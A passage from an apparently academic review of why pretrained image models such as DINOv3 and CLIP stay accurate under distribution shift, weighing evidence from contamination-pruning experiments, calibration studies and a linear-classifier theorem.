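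Siméoni and colleagues froze the model's weights, trained a linear probe on ImageNet's labelled images and tested the same probe on the shifted test sets. They did the same with DINOv2, the model's predecessor, and with SigLIP 2 and PE (Perception Encoder), two image-text models trained on more than 40 billion image-text pairs. For ViT-22B, a supervised network trained on 3 to 4 billion images with class labels, they quote its developers' published scores, which came from a slightly different procedure. Small differences between ViT-22B and the other models therefore mean little.

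| Model | Pretrained on | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-C (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images | 88.4 | 91.1 | 71.3 | 86.9 | 79.0 | 19.6 |
| DINOv2 | Images | 87.3 | 81.1 | 65.4 | 81.7 | 66.4 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and text | 89.1 | 92.2 | 71.8 | 84.6 | 78.6 | 30.0 |
| PE | Images and text | 89.3 | 92.2 | 71.9 | 89.0 | 80.2 | 22.7 |
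| ViT-22B | Labelled images | 89.5 | 94.3 | – | 83.8 | 74.3 | – |

Scores are percent correct, except in the last column, where lower is better. DINOv3 comes within about a point of the image-text models on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. It beats SigLIP 2 on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, and it has the lowest error on corrupted images. So a model can perform this well under these shifts without training on captions. DINOv3 scores 4.7 points higher than the supervised ViT-22B on ObjectNet and 3.2 points lower on ImageNet-R. ViT-22B is also slightly ahead on ImageNet-V2, the mildest of the shifts, with 83.2% against 81.4%.

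These are plain accuracies, and Siméoni and colleagues don't compute effective robustness for them. But reference accuracy doesn't explain the pattern. Between DINOv2 and DINOv3, ImageNet accuracy rose by only 1.1 points, while ObjectNet accuracy rose by 12.6. Siméoni and colleagues also tested three other large pretrained models, AM-RADIO, AIMv2 and EVA-CLIP. These scored 87.9% or 88.0% on ImageNet, almost the same as DINOv3, but only 68.4% to 71.9% on ObjectNet, about 7 to 11 points lower.

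Those three models also had broad pretraining, two of them on images with text, so breadth does not guarantee results like DINOv3's. Size does not guarantee them either, since Web-DINO, an image-only model with about as many parameters as DINOv3, scored 69.7% on ObjectNet and 75.6% on ImageNet-R. The choice of pretraining images accounts for part of the difference. When Siméoni and colleagues did shorter training runs, using their final mixture instead of unfiltered web images raised accuracy by 2.4 points on ImageNet and 2.5 on ObjectNet.

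DINOv3's pretraining data were also closer to the test data than "Instagram images" suggests. They included ImageNet without its labels, and a tenth of the training used batches of only ImageNet images. Another part consisted of web images chosen for their similarity to existing datasets. The scores therefore come from a model that had already trained on images from the reference distribution, and they don't show how much it had trained on sketches or unusual viewpoints.

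### Calibration under shift

If broad pretraining makes a classifier's representation more reliable, its stated probabilities might also hold up better. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks to study this and related questions. Four of the tasks use medical images:

- tumour patches from Camelyon17, with a change in staining;
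- chest X-rays, with changes in scanner, patients and the frequency of disease;
- photographs of the retina, with the same three changes;
- mammograms from different scanners, which the classifier sorts by breast density.

The other four use everyday images. Living17 and Entity30 change the subpopulations within each class, the wildlife-camera task changes the location and how often each species appears, and DomainNet switches from photographs to other kinds of pictures, such as sketches.

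Roschewitz and colleagues trained networks of six designs from random weights. They also fine-tuned DINOv2 and MAE, which were pretrained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which were pretrained on images with text. For the medical tasks they added BioMedCLIP, a biomedical image-text model. They measured the calibration error defined earlier and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the target values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

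The fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated on the shifted data by both measures. They were still better calibrated than networks trained from scratch after the researchers had corrected those networks' probabilities with one of the strongest methods available. A further test indicated that the advantage came from pretraining rather than from the foundation models' larger size. The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which also rewards accuracy, so part of it reflects more correct answers.

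Pretrained models still needed correction, however. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant $T$ before converting them to probabilities, and chooses $T$ on held-out reference data. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it worked better under shift when they added pictures of textures to this data, about one for every ten reference images, even for unrelated tasks such as mammography. For the fine-tuned models, this gave the best balance between reference and shifted calibration on six of the eight datasets, although it often made calibration on the reference data worse. Averaging the predictions of three fine-tuned models, after correcting each one separately, gave the best results overall, and in that case the texture pictures did not help.

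A network trained from scratch is a weak baseline, and comparison with a stronger one can reverse the result. Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, compared two zero-shot CLIP-type models with two supervised models of the same size. The supervised models were trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, and then on ordinary ImageNet. The CLIP-type models were more accurate on ImageNet-R, but they were overconfident and had higher calibration error on both ImageNet and ImageNet-R. An earlier study reached a different conclusion about CLIP, which Vishniakov and colleagues attribute to that study's use of OpenAI's original models instead of later reproductions.

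These findings are compatible with those of Roschewitz and colleagues, because a fine-tuned classifier, unlike a zero-shot one, has had labelled data to adjust its confidence on. If calibration matters, the evidence supports fine-tuning a foundation model over training from scratch, but it doesn't show that unlabelled pretraining gives better calibration than pretraining on many labelled classes.

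### How unlabelled images can link two domains

In *Connect, Not Collapse*, Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022) offer a theory of how contrastive pretraining can help a classifier trained on sketches work on photographs. The altered copies of an image used in this pretraining usually differ drastically from the original. An alteration can keep as little as 8% of an image or remove its colours, so a fragment of a clock photograph may look like a fragment of a clock sketch. Over many images, such overlaps link clock photographs to clock sketches without anyone labelling either.

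Shen and colleagues describe this as a network of images. The strength of the link between two images is the probability that pretraining draws them as two altered copies of one original. There are four kinds of link:

- $\rho$, between images of the same class and domain;
- $\alpha$, between images of the same class in different domains;
- $\beta$, between images of different classes in the same domain;
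- $\gamma$, between images that differ in both.

A classifier trained in one domain works in the other if

$$\rho > \max(\alpha, \beta) \quad\text{and}\quad \min(\alpha, \beta) > \gamma.$$

An alteration should most often leave both class and domain unchanged, and should change just one of them more often than both. For example, a photograph of a clock should look more like a sketch of a clock, or like a photograph of a butterfly, than like a sketch of a butterfly.

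Their smallest example has four images: a clock sketch, a butterfly sketch, a clock photograph and a butterfly photograph. The link strengths form a matrix $A$ with one row and one column for each image:

| | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch | $\rho$ | $\beta$ | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ |
| Butterfly sketch | $\beta$ | $\rho$ | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ |
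| Clock photo | $\alpha$ | $\gamma$ | $\rho$ | $\beta$ |
| Butterfly photo | $\gamma$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\rho$ |

The matrix $A$ has four eigenvectors, each a pattern of values over the four images that $A$ only rescales. The eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For the version of contrastive learning they analyse, the best three-number representation comes from the three eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The last column of the next table uses invented strengths of $\rho = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$, $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\gamma = 0.05$, scaled so that each row of the matrix sums to 1.

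| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Eigenvalue | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | $\rho+\alpha+\beta+\gamma$ | 1.0 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | $\rho+\beta-\alpha-\gamma$ | 0.6 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | $\rho+\alpha-\beta-\gamma$ | 0.5 |
| Mixed | + | − | − | + | $\rho+\gamma-\alpha-\beta$ | 0.3 |

The representation can hold only three patterns, so it drops the mixed one. Each image's coordinates are the square roots of the remaining eigenvalues, with the signs in that table. The clock sketch is at $(1, 0.77, 0.71)$ and the butterfly sketch is at $(1, 0.77, -0.71)$. A linear classifier trained on these two sketches can only use the third coordinate, because the other two are identical. The clock photograph is at $(1, -0.77, 0.71)$ and the butterfly photograph is at $(1, -0.77, -0.71)$, so the same classifier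 classifies both correctly without training on any labelled photographs.

Suppose that the clocks in the sketches and the butterflies in the photographs are yellow, so that $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ swap values. The class pattern's eigenvalue falls to 0.3 and the mixed pattern's rises to 0.5, so pretraining keeps the mixed pattern instead. The third coordinate is still positive for the clock sketch and negative for the butterfly sketch, but it is now negative for the clock photograph and positive for the butterfly photograph, so the classifier gets both photographs wrong and only the sketches right.

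For $r$ classes with $n$ images in each combination of class and domain, Shen and colleagues prove that, with high probability and for large enough $n$,

$$\text{error in the new domain} \le \frac{C(r)}{\eta^4\,(\min(\alpha,\beta)-\gamma)^2\, n},$$

where $C(r)$ grows polynomially with the number of classes and $\eta$ is the strength of a penalty on large weights in the classifier. The guarantee improves with more images and with a larger margin in the condition. A similar result holds for more than two domains, so one pretrained model could in principle serve many.

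In the example, the second coordinate still separates sketches from photographs perfectly. Many older methods are designed to remove such differences between domains, but this theory only requires domain and class to lie along separate directions. So although the medical centre can be predicted almost perfectly from the representations of the pathology models described earlier, a tumour classifier built on them won't necessarily fail at a new centre. It may fail if the centre is a spurious feature in the reference data.

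Shen and colleagues tested the theory on DomainNet. They estimated the strength of the links by training classifiers to tell two groups of altered images apart, reasoning that groups which are hard to separate overlap a lot. A fine-tuned CLIP model had an average error of 4.6% for the same class in different domains, 1.4% for different classes in the same domain and 0.5% when both differed, which fits the condition. Across twelve pairs of training and test domains, a formula based on the ratios $\alpha/\gamma$ and $\beta/\gamma$ accounted for 78% of the variation in how well pretrained classifiers generalised. Twelve pairs are few for a formula with two fitted exponents, but a second experiment changed the links directly by pretraining only on the images whose domain was easiest to recognise, which presumably do least to connect the domains. Accuracy in the new domain was 4 to 16 points lower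 than with random subsets of the same size.

Class and domain directions were less neatly arranged on DomainNet than in the four-image example. If the theory held exactly, linear classifiers trained separately on each domain would have the same direction for a class, with a cosine similarity of 1. The average similarity was 0.19, which was still about ten times the similarity between class and domain directions.

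Contrastive pretraining followed by fine-tuning on one domain's labels reached an average of 44.9% in the other domain, compared with 37.7% for ordinary supervised training with the same image alterations. Adding unlabelled images from DomainNet's remaining domains raised this to 51.7%, which is good evidence that broader pretraining helps. In all these experiments, though, the pretraining data included unlabelled images from the test domain. The theory explains how a classifier can generalise to a domain that pretraining has linked to the reference data. If a hospital's stain resembles nothing in the pretraining data, its slides are not linked to the reference data, and the theory makes no prediction about them.

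### Comparisons with strong supervised models

The most direct objection to the first view is that supervised models often do as well or better on the same tests. Vishniakov and colleagues tested four models, each with a little under 90 million parameters, on seven variants of ImageNet. The supervised models were more accurate on most of them, including ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C. The CLIP-type models did better only on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

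Goldblum, Souri and colleagues reached a similar result in *Battle of the Backbones*, from more than 1,500 training runs. They ranked pretrained networks by their accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and on a task with computer-generated training images and real test images. ConvNeXt-Base and SwinV2-Base, two modern designs pretrained with labels on ImageNet-21K, came first and second, and a CLIP model came third.

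One reply is that these tests favour models trained on ImageNet's labels. Vishniakov and colleagues think this likely, since every variant uses ImageNet's classes. A supervised model has learned from many examples what each class covers, while a zero-shot classifier has only the class's name. The supervised models in their study scored 85.5% on ImageNet, about 18 points more than the CLIP-type models, and higher accuracy on the reference data normally brings higher accuracy on shifted data. The CLIP-type models still did better on paintings and sketches, which is strong evidence of effective robustness. But this gives little reason to prefer them for a task much like ImageNet, where the supervised models were more accurate.

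Another comparison in the same study makes CLIP look better than it should. Vishniakov and colleagues divided each model's error rate on images with some difficulty, such as poor light or an unusual texture, by its overall error rate on ImageNet. The CLIP-type models had lower ratios, but a higher overall error rate also lowers the ratio. If two models are both right on 60% of dark images, the ratio is about 1.2 for a model with 67% overall accuracy and 2.8 for one with 85.5%.

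Goldblum and colleagues reply instead that the supervised models had more pretraining data. Most of the self-supervised models in their comparison had learned only from the images in ordinary ImageNet. Among models with pretraining sets of similar size, self-supervised and image-text models classified both reference and shifted data better than supervised ones did. Network design also affected the ranking. Among plain vision transformers, CLIP was the best at classification, ahead of even the one trained with labels on ImageNet-21K.

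Goldblum and colleagues tested almost no models larger than ConvNeXt-Base and warned that the ranking might change at greater scale. The DINOv3 results suggest that it did. DINOv3 has about 75 times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-Base and was pretrained on far more images. Its probe was trained on ImageNet's labels, so unfamiliar class names can't lower its score. It scored higher than ViT-22B on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, but the procedures differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

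A supervised model trained on 21,000 classes, or on billions of labelled images, has also had broad training, so its success is evidence more against the need for unlabelled data than against the value of breadth. Most of the supervised models that did badly in Radford and colleagues' comparison had been trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

CLIP compares better with supervised models in tests outside ImageNet's classes. Vishniakov and colleagues trained linear probes for 19 varied tasks, where both CLIP-type models averaged 72.2%, the supervised ConvNeXt 71.0% and the supervised transformer 67.8%. Radford and colleagues had earlier found that probes on CLIP beat probes on the best ImageNet model in 21 of 27 datasets. One exception was PatchCamelyon, a set of lymph-node patches labelled for tumour, where both models did poorly. Vishniakov and colleagues recommend a supervised ConvNeXt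 for data close to ImageNet and a CLIP model when the shift is serious. The probe results support the advice about CLIP only indirectly, because each probe was trained and tested on the same dataset. They show that CLIP's representation suits many tasks, but they don't test whether a classifier for one task stays accurate when its data changes.

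## The view that robustness comes from having seen the test domain

CLIP and DINOv3 classify paintings and sketches far better than networks trained only on ImageNet, but they were pretrained on images from the web, which contains many paintings and sketches. The second view holds that most of their robustness comes from having such pictures in the pretraining data. If so, a pretrained classifier should do well in domains that its pretraining data covered, and lose about as much accuracy as any other network in domains that it didn't.

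Taori and colleagues tested 204 classifiers. Above 76% accuracy on ImageNet, most of the models with clearly positive effective robustness had trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. But some models trained on extra data had no effective robustness, so the amount of data couldn't be the whole explanation.

### Narrowing the cause to the training data

Fang and colleagues considered five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the distribution they come from, the captions in training, the text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective. Earlier work had ruled out the number of images, since training on more of them moves a model along the line but not above it.

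To test the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed a single set of images with both captions and class labels. Many ImageNet images are from the photo-sharing site Flickr, which still supplies the title, description and tags that the photographer wrote, so they used this text to build a dataset called ImageNet-Captions. They started from the 14.2 million image addresses in a 2011 release of ImageNet and kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 standard classes. They then dropped images outside the usual training set and texts with profanity, which left 463,622 images. For 94% of these, the text included the name of the class.

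Fang and colleagues trained a CLIP model on images and their captions, and an ordinary classifier with the same image encoder on the same images and their labels. On most of the natural shifts, the two kinds of model followed the same trend, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP. They also tried starting from the text encoder of OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million captions. This made the new model more accurate but gave it no effective robustness. However, a small benefit from captions would have been hard to detect because the models were weak. The best caption format gave 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and only 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch.

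Fang and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, keeping the web images and removing most of the language. They pretrained an encoder on the images of YFCC-15M with SimCLR, a contrastive method that uses no text. For labels, they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes and kept the 1.7 million images whose caption matched exactly one class. After fine-tuning on these, the classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%. Pretraining on images alone can therefore give effective robustness similar to CLIP's when the images are the same.

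The contrastive objective did not explain the robustness either. Models pretrained on ImageNet's own images with SimCLRv2, SimSiam or SwAV, three related self-supervised methods, had little or no effective robustness. Self-supervised pretraining on the same narrow set of images therefore doesn't make a classifier robust.

Fang and colleagues also ran more than a hundred experiments with different prompts, some with random words around the class name. Certain prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the classifier less accurate. Mixing a model's answers with random guesses has the same effect, because the accuracy of random guesses doesn't fall under a shift.

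That left the training distribution as the main cause. Crabbé and colleagues later measured the same contrast on more models. CLIP models pretrained on web collections were robust, while those pretrained on ImageNet-Captions typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. This is only a partial replication, because Fang and colleagues supplied the ImageNet-Captions models. Crabbé and colleagues also found that many of the robust encoders, but none of the non-robust ones, had a few outputs with values far above the average. These outliers could help identify robust encoders when a developer keeps the pretraining data secret, though some robust encoders lack them.

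Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the diversity of the web images. But their experiments can't separate diversity from resemblance to the test sets, since a more diverse collection is also more likely to contain sketches. Shi and colleagues' results fit the resemblance explanation somewhat better, because ImageNet and YFCC models differed little in robustness once the researchers accounted for accuracy on both kinds of image.

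### Mixing data sources

If diversity itself made models robust, combining several sources of images should help. In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this with captioned images from six sources: Flickr (through YFCC), Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo company Shutterstock, and two collections from general web pages, LAION and Conceptual Captions. They trained CLIP models on each source, using 5 to 15 million image-text pairs.

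No source produced the most robust models on every shift. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, which differs least from ImageNet, models from all six sources followed the same trend. Each source probably helps with the kinds of picture it contains, although Nguyen and colleagues did not count the pictures of each kind.

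They then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION. The trend for these models lay between the trends for the two sources, and it stayed there when they used all 30 million pairs. Changing the proportions moved the trend smoothly from one source's to the other's. Averaging the outputs of a YFCC model and a LAION model produced a classifier on the same trend as a model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how a new source would affect robustness without retraining on all the data.

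The Gaussian model used earlier to derive accuracy on the line shows how mixing can dilute robustness. Let the weights $\theta$ be the average of $yx$ over the training data. Suppose that one source has class means $\pm(\mu + c\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the direction of the shift and $c$ is positive, and that the other source has class means $\pm\mu$. If a share $q$ of the data comes from the first source, then $\theta = \mu + qc\Delta$. With $\Delta$ perpendicular to $\mu$, the classifier's height above the line on the probit scale is

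$$\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{qc}{\sqrt{\lVert\mu\rVert^2 + q^2c^2}}.$$

This is zero when $q = 0$ and largest when $q = 1$. It doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data in the same proportions would not help. Averaging two linear classifiers also averages their weights, so an ensemble behaves like a mixture here. Nguyen and colleagues prove a related result for a two-class problem.

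This counts against the first view, because the broader collection was less robust on each shift than the best single source. Still, a developer who doesn't know which shift to expect can't pick the best source, and a mixture at least avoids relying on the worst one alone. The comparison also concerns effective robustness, so a larger mixed dataset can still give higher accuracy on shifted data by moving the model further along its line.

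### Removing near-duplicates of the test images

A more direct test is to remove the familiar images from the pretraining data and train again. OpenAI never released CLIP's pretraining data, so researchers use LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly classified about 35% of the sketches with no close counterpart in that collection, and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

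That correlation doesn't show how much of CLIP's overall accuracy depends on such images. To find out, the researchers made LAION as unlike each test set as ImageNet is. They used a CLIP image encoder to measure the similarity $s$ between two images, and removed a web image $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x) > \max_{z \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t,z).$$

For example, if the ImageNet image closest to a test sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6 to it, the researchers remove every web image with a higher similarity to that sketch. They first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch then removed 8.3 million images.

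After researchers pruned close copies of ImageNet-Sketch images from the training data, a CLIP model scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2% without pruning. It scored 68.3% on ImageNet. Based on the trend for ImageNet-trained networks, a network with that ImageNet accuracy would score only about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. When the researchers pruned for six test sets at once, accuracy was 44.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and fell from 72.9% to 67.9% on ImageNet-R. Close copies of the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

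However, the pruned data still contained many sketches. The procedure could remove a sketch of a dog that resembled a test image while leaving sketches of cats and chairs. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point this out. They did not try to remove every sketch, because that would have required a nearly perfect detector and deciding how to treat borderline cases such as tattoos.

### Removing the whole domain

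*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, took on that harder task. It distinguishes sample contamination, where the pretraining data include copies of test images, from domain contamination, where they include other images of the same kind. The 2023 experiment had dealt only with sample contamination.

The researchers divided images mainly by texture. Natural images were photographs and realistic computer images that keep fine texture, while renditions were sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified texture. Collages, images that were mostly text and other mixed cases counted as ambiguous. The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images and 1,000 images from each of twelve test sets, and trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled LAION images.

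They chose one classifier to find natural images and another to find renditions, and set strict thresholds for both. On validation images, 98% of the images each classifier accepted belonged to its class, but the natural-image classifier found only 41% of the natural images. They then ran both classifiers on the 200 million LAION images to create LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million.

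The researchers also ran the classifiers on the data left in the 2023 experiment after pruning for all six test sets. At least 6.4% of these images, more than ten million, were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. In several test sets, at least 5% of the images came from the wrong domain. The researchers made cleaned versions without these images, because photographs in a test of renditions would make a model trained on photographs look better at recognising renditions than it is.

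They then trained CLIP models from scratch on equally large datasets. The next table gives the models' average accuracy on five cleaned test sets of natural images and seven of renditions.

| Pretraining data (57 million images) | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
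| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

Without renditions in its pretraining data, the model lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions and none on natural images. Replacing some natural images with clear renditions, as in the mixtures in the last two rows, was enough to restore the accuracy on renditions, while accuracy on natural images fell by about one point. The random sample has more ambiguous images than LAION-Natural as well as more renditions, and this result helps to rule out the ambiguous images as the cause of the difference.

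This is the strongest evidence for the second view, at least for changes of style, but it doesn't settle the matter for other shifts. On ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, which consist of photographs, the LAION-Natural model had as much effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION. Training on web photographs may help a model cope with odd viewpoints and backgrounds in general, or the photographs may already include the ones in the tests. Either explanation is possible, because nobody removed photographs with those viewpoints and backgrounds from the training data.

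Natural images did help somewhat with renditions. When the researchers gradually added renditions to a fixed set of natural images, models that had started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The best ratio for overall accuracy is less clear, because the paper's text puts it between one and three natural images per rendition, while a caption puts it between one and three renditions per natural image.

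All of these models used ViT-B/32, a fairly small image encoder, and trained on at most 57 million images, while leading models train on billions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the result to hold at larger scale. On most of the rendition sets, a model trained only on natural images stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of one trained on a random sample as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images. That steady ratio is decent evidence for their expectation, though 57 million is still far from billions. More variety in billions of photographs might narrow the difference, but nothing in the measured range suggests that it would.

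### When broad coverage is enough

An obvious reply is that users want a model with wide coverage and don't mind why it works. If a company needs to sort pictures from the web, a model that classifies paintings correctly because it learned from other paintings meets that need. The mixing results support this, since adding the renditions more than doubled accuracy in one domain and barely reduced it in the other. On this view, "contamination" benefits nearly everyone except people who use test sets to study generalisation, for whom it is a problem.

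The reply works as long as the data in use resemble the pretraining data. It fails for a hospital with an unusual stain, a factory with its own type of sensor, or any source whose images are private or didn't exist when the developer collected the pretraining data. A high score on ImageNet-Sketch is poor evidence of how a model will perform in such places if the score comes from training on millions of web sketches. Users often can't check for overlap, because many developers don't publish their pretraining data. Nguyen and colleagues' results also suggest that adding sources indiscriminately can weaken robustness to the shift a user cares about.

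### LAION-C

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, tried to build a test that web data had not already covered. ImageNet-C was once such a test, but blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures are common online, and the researchers easily found examples in LAION. They replaced these changes with six artificial distortions:

- a mosaic, in which small tiles of the image become other pictures of similar colour;
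- a glitch effect, with shifted strips and colours;
- bent vertical lines that keep the colours but break up the contours;
- overlapping geometric shapes laid on top of the image;
- stickers, which are patches of other images that hide parts of the object;
- a checkerboard of lighter and darker squares.

Each distortion has five strengths, and the classifier chooses among 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair. LAION-C is further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of distance between image collections. LAION-C's distorted images are therefore less familiar than ImageNet-C's, but the web does contain some similar images, such as glitch art and photo mosaics.

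Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, some trained only on ImageNet and others on web-scale data. They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, over 11,400 trials. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 classes.

Some of the results support this view. One large model, pretrained on two billion web images and fine-tuned on ImageNet, correctly classified 99.8% of the undistorted images but only 24.6% of those with stickers and 45.2% of the mosaics. After further fine-tuning on about 336,000 images with the same distortions, its accuracy rose to 67.4% on the images with stickers and 80.6% on the mosaics. The distorted images therefore still contained enough information to classify them, but the model needed to have seen such distortions before it could use that information.

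The comparison with people favours the first view. The best models matched the best participants on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people were still more accurate on the strongest vertical lines. On stickers, shapes and checkerboards, the best model was far more accurate than the best person. Even before the extra fine-tuning, the model just described correctly classified 88.2% of the checkerboard images and 69.8% of the glitched ones. It's hard to attribute these results entirely to similar pictures in the pretraining data.

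However, beating people doesn't show that a model recognises objects as reliably as they do. Models and people tended to make mistakes on different images. Their agreement ranged from 0 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 means that their mistakes coincide no more often than chance and 1 means that they err on exactly the same images. Li and colleagues think that the best models use many cues at once, probably including the background. That works when a sticker hides a dog but leaves the grass around it visible, but it could mislead a model when the background changes as well. These results are also for the best of 58 models, and older ones did much worse.

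### Choosing images as a form of supervision

The word "unlabelled" suggests that nobody shaped the data, which makes it harder to know what a model has seen. Lao (2026), in *Position*, argues that visual pretraining without labels still depends on human supervision, because photographers choose what to centre in the frame and dataset builders choose which pictures to keep. In Lao's examples, a web search for "tiger" mostly returns centred animals in standard poses, and a search for "cup" returns cups whose handles often point to the right. A model trained on such pictures learns these regularities even without labels.

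Contrastive learning depends on the choice of alterations and on the assumption that one object fills the frame. Two crops of a street scene may show different objects, and a microscope image may have no main object.

Lao supports the point with results from the DINO family. A linear probe's accuracy on ImageNet rose with the number of pretraining images as long as these were centred on objects, but fell when the data included more generic images. Lao concludes that the objective no longer suited the data. The results measure accuracy on ImageNet, not robustness, but they show that more unlabelled data can make a representation worse for a given task.

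In the dispute about contamination, this argument implies that a test set can resemble the pretraining data in more than style. For example, a photograph of a new object, taken in the usual way, is framed like much of the pretraining data. Lao also warns that researchers may credit a new method with robustness that came from the choice of pretraining images. Lao proposes that papers disclose their data sources, filtering methods and training augmentations, and how far the pretraining domain overlaps with the task domain. Lao accepts that it is sensible to exploit a match between pretraining data and task, and asks only that researchers say when they do so.

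### A domain absent from the web

Suppose a laboratory builds a new kind of imaging instrument whose pictures have never been put online. It fine-tunes a web-pretrained model on labelled photographs of some objects, then uses it to classify the instrument's pictures of the same objects. On the first view, the classifier should still lie above the line for networks trained from scratch, because it has learned from varied images which differences to ignore. Adding more web images of other kinds to the pretraining data should raise its effective robustness further.

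If the second view is right, the classifier will fall back to roughly that line, however many more web images the model is pretrained on. Its accuracy should then recover sharply if the laboratory adds unlabelled pictures from the instrument to the pretraining data, much as accuracy on renditions did when Mayilvahanan and colleagues replaced photographs with renditions.

The experiment with renditions comes closest to this test, and its result was nearer to the second prediction. But a strict version of the second view, with no transfer at all between domains, is probably wrong. The model trained on photographs still classified 17.8% of the renditions correctly, whereas guessing among hundreds of classes would give around 1% or less. Some of that accuracy may come from a few renditions left in its training data, since the natural-image classifier was imperfect. But those renditions don't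 easily explain why extra photographs reduced the number of renditions that a model needed.

In many practical cases, the pretraining data cover the test domain only partly. They may contain the test style only in images of other objects, and the test objects only in other styles. In the 2023 experiment, CLIP was trained on photographs of dogs and on many sketches, though not those most similar to the test images, and it still classified 45% of the test sketches correctly. Mayilvahanan and colleagues left open whether it can combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketched dog. If it can, a model might lose little accuracy on a hospital's stain that appeared in its pretraining data only on other types of tissue, but it could still lose a lot on a stain that never appeared there.

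## The view that pretraining helps with some shifts and not others

Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who defend the third view, explain robustness by how the shifted data differ from the labelled data used for fine-tuning, whereas the first two views explain it by what the pretraining data contain. They argue that pretraining helps with extrapolation but not with bias. A classifier of cats and dogs fine-tuned on daytime photographs has learned nothing about darkness from its labels, so pretraining can determine how it handles a photograph taken at night. But if 90% of the cats in the labelled data are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the classifier will learn from the labels to rely on the setting, whether or not it was pretrained.

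### A theorem about linear classifiers

The argument begins with a linear classifier, which chooses between the classes $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ by the sign of a score, $w \cdot x$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $w$ in small steps to reduce the logistic loss on the reference data,

$$L(w) = \sum_{(x,y)} \ln\left(1 + e^{-y\,(w \cdot x)}\right).$$

Cohen-Wang and colleagues make two assumptions. The reference inputs lie in a subspace $W$ that is smaller than the whole input space, which means that some features don't vary in the reference data. The loss also has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because the weights would then keep growing. Suppose training starts from weights $w_{\text{init}}$, which may be random or come from pretraining. With a suitable step size, it converges to

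$$\hat{w} = w^*_{\text{ref}} + \text{proj}_{W^\perp} w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the reference data and lies in $W$. The second is the part of the initial weights at right angles to $W$.

In the proof, the gradient is a sum of the reference inputs, each multiplied by some number. Every training step therefore moves the weights within $W$ and leaves the part at right angles to $W$ unchanged. Within $W$ the loss has a single lowest point, which training reaches from any starting weights.

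For example, a training set might have eight labelled points in two dimensions. Four are at $(1, 0)$, three labelled positive and one negative. The other four are at $(-1, 0)$, one labelled positive and three negative. The best first weight gives the positive class a probability of 75% at $(1, 0)$, so $1/(1 + e^{-w_1}) = 3/4$ and $w_1 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The second feature is always zero, so training never changes the second weight.

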